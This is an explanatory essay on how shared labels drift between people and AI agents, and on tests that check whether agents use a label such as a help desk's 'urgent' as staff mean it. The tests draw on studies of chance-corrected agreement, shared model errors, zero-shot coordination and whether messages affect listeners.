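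People in a mixed group could try to prevent drift simply by never changing their usage. In the naming game, they would then be committed agents. Suppose a share p of the population are people who always say A, while the AI agents also know a rival word, B. With x, y and z as before for the agents that hold only A, only B and both, subtracting the two equations for committed agents gives

d(x − y)/dt = z(x − y) + p(y + 1.5z)

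The second term always favours the people's word, A. Suppose the population is 2% such people, 35% agents with only A, 39% agents with only B and 24% agents with both. The first term is then −0.0096 and the second is +0.015. Their sum is positive, so A gains on B even though B has more users. Once all the agents have settled on A, a few stray uses of B die out.

Language models won't follow these equations exactly, because they can be biased toward B from the start and the critical mass varies widely between models. But persistent partners can change a convention quickly. In one population that Bin Tareaf followed, six committed agents out of 24 overturned an established convention within 162 games.

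The harder condition to meet is that people keep to their own wording. In the groups that Chen and colleagues studied, people changed their wording more than the agents did. In one group of 24, a third of whom were agents, the researchers told the agents to keep to their own descriptions. The group agreed less, but the agents had more influence on the kind of description it used. A company that wanted its own words to survive would probably have to ask its staff to stick to them, or use a program that never changes its wording.

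Even then, the equation describes only which word gets adopted. Suppose staff at the help desk always say "urgent", and the agents drop "P1" and say it too. The agents may still apply it to angry messages instead of costly delays, and a dictionary can't fix a difference in which messages the word covers. The groups of 24 had only one tangram to describe, so their results couldn't show such a difference either.

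Staff do supply examples of what they mean, but mostly of common cases, so the agents get little evidence of where a label's boundary lies. If the help desk gets 1,000 tickets a week and staff label 5% of them, the agents see 50 human labels a week. If one ticket in 200 is of a particular borderline kind, staff will label one about every four weeks, while the agents label nearly five a week on their own.

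A fixed hearer like the one in Vaduguru and colleagues' training does more to prevent drift than a committed agent, because it has to choose a picture from each description and chooses the wrong one if the description has drifted. Staff could do the same for "urgent" by acting on the agents' labels and sending back tickets that aren't urgent, but they would also have to check the tickets the agents hadn't labeled urgent.

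## How can one test whether a shared label means what people mean by it?

The most direct test is to have people and agents separately label the same new cases, including cases where rival concepts would lead to different labels. Easier tests are also useful, but agents can pass several of them without using the label as people do. The table lists six tests. The first five are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, while the sixth instead checks whether the label has any effect at all.

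| Test | Who could pass without sharing the human concept |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents agree with each other more than by chance | Copies of a model that all make the same mistake |
| 2. Agents agree with people on clear cases | Agents whose concept differs only at the edges |
| 3. Agents agree with people on borderline and new cases | Agents with a rival concept that nobody thought to test |
| 4. The label changes when the feature people care about changes | Agents that also respond to a feature nobody varied |
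| 5. The label works between partners with no shared history | Strangers with similar training |
| 6. The label changes what the listener does | Agents that obey the label whatever it means |

### Two hundred tickets

Suppose a company has two models label 200 help desk tickets as urgent or not urgent. The staff consider 150 clear and 50 borderline, and their majority view sets the standard. The models agree with each other on 190 tickets, or 95%. Each model matches the staff as follows.

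| Tickets | Number | Matches with staff | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 150 | 147 | 98% |
| Borderline | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 177 | 88.5% |

The overall rate depends on the mix of tickets. If a simple filter handles the easy ones, borderline tickets might make up 60% of what the models see in real use. The match would then be 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 60% = 75.2%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 50 borderline tickets, and the true match rate for such tickets could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. That range puts the match in real use between about 67% and 83%.

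One cannot detect this from the models' 95% agreement with each other. Each model differs from the staff on 23 tickets, and the models differ from each other on 10. With two possible labels, the models disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If both are wrong on s tickets, then 2 × (23 − s) = 10, so they give the same wrong answer on 18 tickets.

### Agreement between agents, corrected for chance

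Two agents that label nearly everything "not urgent" will agree on most tickets even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa, which *HumanVQA* (2026) uses to compare models with people, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both models label half the tickets urgent, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%, and 95% agreement gives κ = 0.90. If both label only 10% urgent, chance agreement is 0.1² + 0.9² = 82%, and the same 95% agreement gives κ = 0.72.

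Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks. In four tasks with rare labels, they agreed more than 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for several coders, was below 0.45. With so few positive cases, changing one label can change alpha a lot, so it is best to also report the raw agreement and the label's frequency.

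Accurate models also agree by chance, because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors agree on at least 81% of items. For the two help desk models, accuracy alone predicts about 80% agreement, so the observed 95% shows that their errors overlap. Part of the overlap arises because borderline tickets are hard for both, but if their errors were independent within each kind of ticket, the models would share only about 8 errors instead of the actual 18.

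None of these corrections shows whether the agents agree with people. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found that language models agreed with each other on emotion concepts more than groups of people did, and suggested that shared training data may be the cause. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern for abstract concepts, where all 21 models resembled people far less than people resembled each other.

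### Agreement with people on clear cases

Comparing agents with people on clear cases catches large mismatches, such as two swapped labels. Nakamura and colleagues also gave their texts to 13 language models. They held out one of the three human coders at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed on its label. In the seven tasks with the more reliable human labels, the models matched the held-out person on 89% of clear texts and 66% of the others.

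With three human coders and two labels, any disagreement is a two-to-one split. The second figure, 66%, is therefore how often the models chose the majority label on texts that divided the coders, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. In the study, 165 crowd workers agreed with the three coders less than recent models did. A company that used such workers as its standard might blame a model for the workers' mistakes. But the three coders were the researchers, and had no training or discussion beforehand, so a trained team would probably agree with each other more.

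A test needs to have the model label cases, because a correct definition doesn't show that the model can apply the label. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts and found that they often failed to apply concepts they had just defined correctly.

### Cases that separate rival concepts

Angry customers often have serious problems, so most tickets can't show whether "urgent" means that a delay would be costly or that the customer sounds angry. A polite message from a shop that can't take payments would distinguish these meanings, as would a furious one about the colour of a logo.

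*Controversial stimuli* (2019) describes how to construct images that two image-recognition models label differently. A program starts with random noise and gradually adjusts it until the models disagree. People then label the image, which shows which model's category boundary is closer to theirs. At least one model must be wrong about each image, so the test can't be too easy for both.

This method can't find errors that the models share. If the company's staff reviewed only the tickets on which its two models disagreed, they would see 10 tickets and miss all 18 shared errors. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first label a random sample, which can reveal some of the shared errors, and only then use disagreement between models to find difficult texts.

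A low score on borderline cases should also be compared with how often people agree with each other on those cases. If staff agree on 95% of the borderline tickets, a model that matches them on 60% has a different concept. If staff agree on only 62%, the model does about as well as another member of staff, and the label is vague.

One way to tell whether disagreement comes from unclear instructions is to clarify the definition and repeat the test. When Nakamura and colleagues did this for one task, agreement among the human coders (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the human coders. Much of the earlier disagreement had therefore come from the instructions. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

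### Changing one feature

An agent can also give the right label for the wrong reason. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this with 197 pairs of images in which an edit changed a familiar number, such as how many legs an animal had. A small model, Qwen-3B, gave the right number for 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 images, it gave the same answer after the edit. It seems to have relied on what such things usually look like, although its 70% score on the normal images would have suggested that it could count.

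*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that letting models compare the two images often improved their accuracy, but that they still sometimes gave the typical answer.

Staff could test "urgent" by writing each ticket in four versions.

| | Waiting costs the customer money | The customer can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | urgent | not urgent |
| Angry | urgent | not urgent |

An agent that responds to tone would instead label the whole bottom row urgent. The two most common versions in practice, angry with a costly problem and polite with a minor one, can't distinguish the two concepts because each version gets the same label under either concept.

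The test covers only the features someone thought to vary, and an edit can change more than intended. For example, a polite rewrite may also be longer, so each edit is worth writing in several versions.

Asking agents for their reasons can suggest other features to vary. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) sorted the rules that people and models gave for visual puzzles into three groups: correct and intended, correct but unintended, and incorrect. In all three, people were more likely than models to describe the puzzles in terms of objects. But a model may not follow the rule it states, so its explanation still has to be tested.

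### Partners with no shared history

Agents that have learned together can succeed by using private conventions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on each other's hints. Agents scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners, but only 2.52 with separately trained agents. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner read it as "play your second card".

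Other-play addresses this by shuffling the colours separately for each player during training, so that conventions tied to a particular colour don't work. In games with 20 people, the best other-play agent averaged 15.75, compared with 9.15 for a leading agent trained only with itself. The self-trained agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed used in training. Testing an agent with partners that are too similar to it can therefore make it look much better at working with others than it is.

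Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, studied pairs of agents that coordinated perfectly while misunderstanding each other. One agent sees a red or green light and sends a signal, and the other opens or closes a switch out of the first agent's sight. These pairs had complementary codes, like the agents described earlier that use "ba" for danger and food in opposite ways. The receiver did the right thing, but not what the sender would have done on hearing the same signal. In about 40% of 1,000 runs, pairs came to misunderstand each other this way in nearly every game. When a third agent joined the pairs, the average reward settled at 0.80 out of 1.

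Groups of three in which everyone could meet from the start almost always avoided the problem, because only two codes fit together in this way. At least two of any three agents must therefore have the same code, and those two fail when paired with each other.

Language models have similar difficulties with strangers. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had one model, "Alice", see a cat or a dog and switch a lamp on or off to tell another model, "Bob", which animal it was. The pair gained 10 points if Bob guessed correctly and lost 10 if he didn't. Alice could instead give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, which guaranteed a total of 5. If Bob interprets the lamp correctly with probability q, signalling earns 10q − 10(1 − q) points on average, which is more than 5 only if q is above 75%.

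Gemini 3 Pro used the lamp to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each treated its own choice as the natural one. Two copies of Gemini coordinated well, so testing only copies of the same model would have missed the problem. Newer models aren't reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol paid to show the animal far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

Models can fail to communicate with a stranger even if they share the same concepts. Both models presumably knew what cats and dogs were and lacked only a convention for the lamp. Success between models also doesn't prove that people would understand the label. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) trained 16 separate groups of agents to communicate about handwritten digits through sketches. With one agent per group, sketches worked between groups 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With 256 agents per group, they worked 90% of the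 time, close to the 95% within groups, but they still looked highly abstract to people. Testing whether a label means what people mean by it therefore requires human partners. So far, models have mostly done worse with people than with copies of themselves.

### Whether the label affects the listener

A label can be closely related to what a speaker does and still communicate nothing. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where a message is related to what the speaker sees or does, from positive listening, where the message changes what the listener does.

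Researchers trained two agents that could exchange messages before choosing their actions in simple games. The messages partly predicted the speaker's next action, scoring 0.202 on a scale where 0 means no relation. When the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it reached the listener, the speaker's original messages still scored 0.198. The relation arose because each agent used the same part of its network to choose messages and actions. When separate networks chose them, the score fell to 0.028. Changing the message had almost no effect on the listener in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

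The second help desk agent might likewise read the ticket itself and ignore the "urgent" label. The company could check by removing the label from some tickets and putting the wrong label on others.

A test should compare the real message both with no message and with a message from a different problem. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) made both comparisons with agents that passed on internal activations instead of words. On a set of maths problems, these messages lowered the accuracy of a small Qwen model by 1 percentage point compared with no message, which looks like almost no effect. But messages from a different problem lowered it by 6.17 points, so the right content raised accuracy by 5.17 points. Comparing the real message only with no message would have hidden both the 6.17-point loss and the 5.17-point gain.

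In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) also separated the effect of a message from the effect of a second chance to think. A small Qwen model answered medical exam questions and could then revise its answers.

| What the receiver got | Wrong answers corrected when the sender was right | Right answers kept when the sender was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 7% | 98% |
| The sender's answer | 39% | 80% |
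| The sender's answer and reasoning | 80% | 42% |

Fuller messages had more influence whether they were right or wrong. An agent that moves every ticket labelled "urgent" up the queue would pass a test of whether the label influences its behaviour, even if the label only meant "written in capital letters".

### What to record about the population

The same labels can score differently depending on who used them and how the agents learned them, so reports of these tests should include at least the following.

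| Record | Result it could distort | How |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Agreement between agents | Regular partners can match almost every time while the population is split |
| Memory | Success with strangers | Agents that remember earlier test games may learn a stranger's usage during the test, so the first game needs a separate score |
| Number of repeated runs | Any average or single result | In the two-agent runs of Kondylidis and colleagues, receivers did what senders would have done 49% of the time on average, but most runs were close to 0% or 100% |
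| Mix of models | Agreement between agents, and success with strangers | Copies share errors, and models from one family may not really be strangers |
| Committed agents | Agreement with people | Agents may copy a label from staff who never change it, without learning where it stops applying |

Which agents interact with each other can affect understanding as well as agreement. When Kondylidis and colleagues kept two of three agents apart during learning, misunderstandings were about as common as in pairs. In Kim's experiments, having many senders learn with a single receiver, or many receivers with a single sender, improved communication with unfamiliar partners much less than letting all the agents interact.

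Testers should also record the exact prompt. Hayler and colleagues found that calling the lamp's two states red and blue, or translating the game into German, changed how models played even though the payoffs stayed the same. A company that tests its agents in English should therefore repeat the tests in any other language its customers use.
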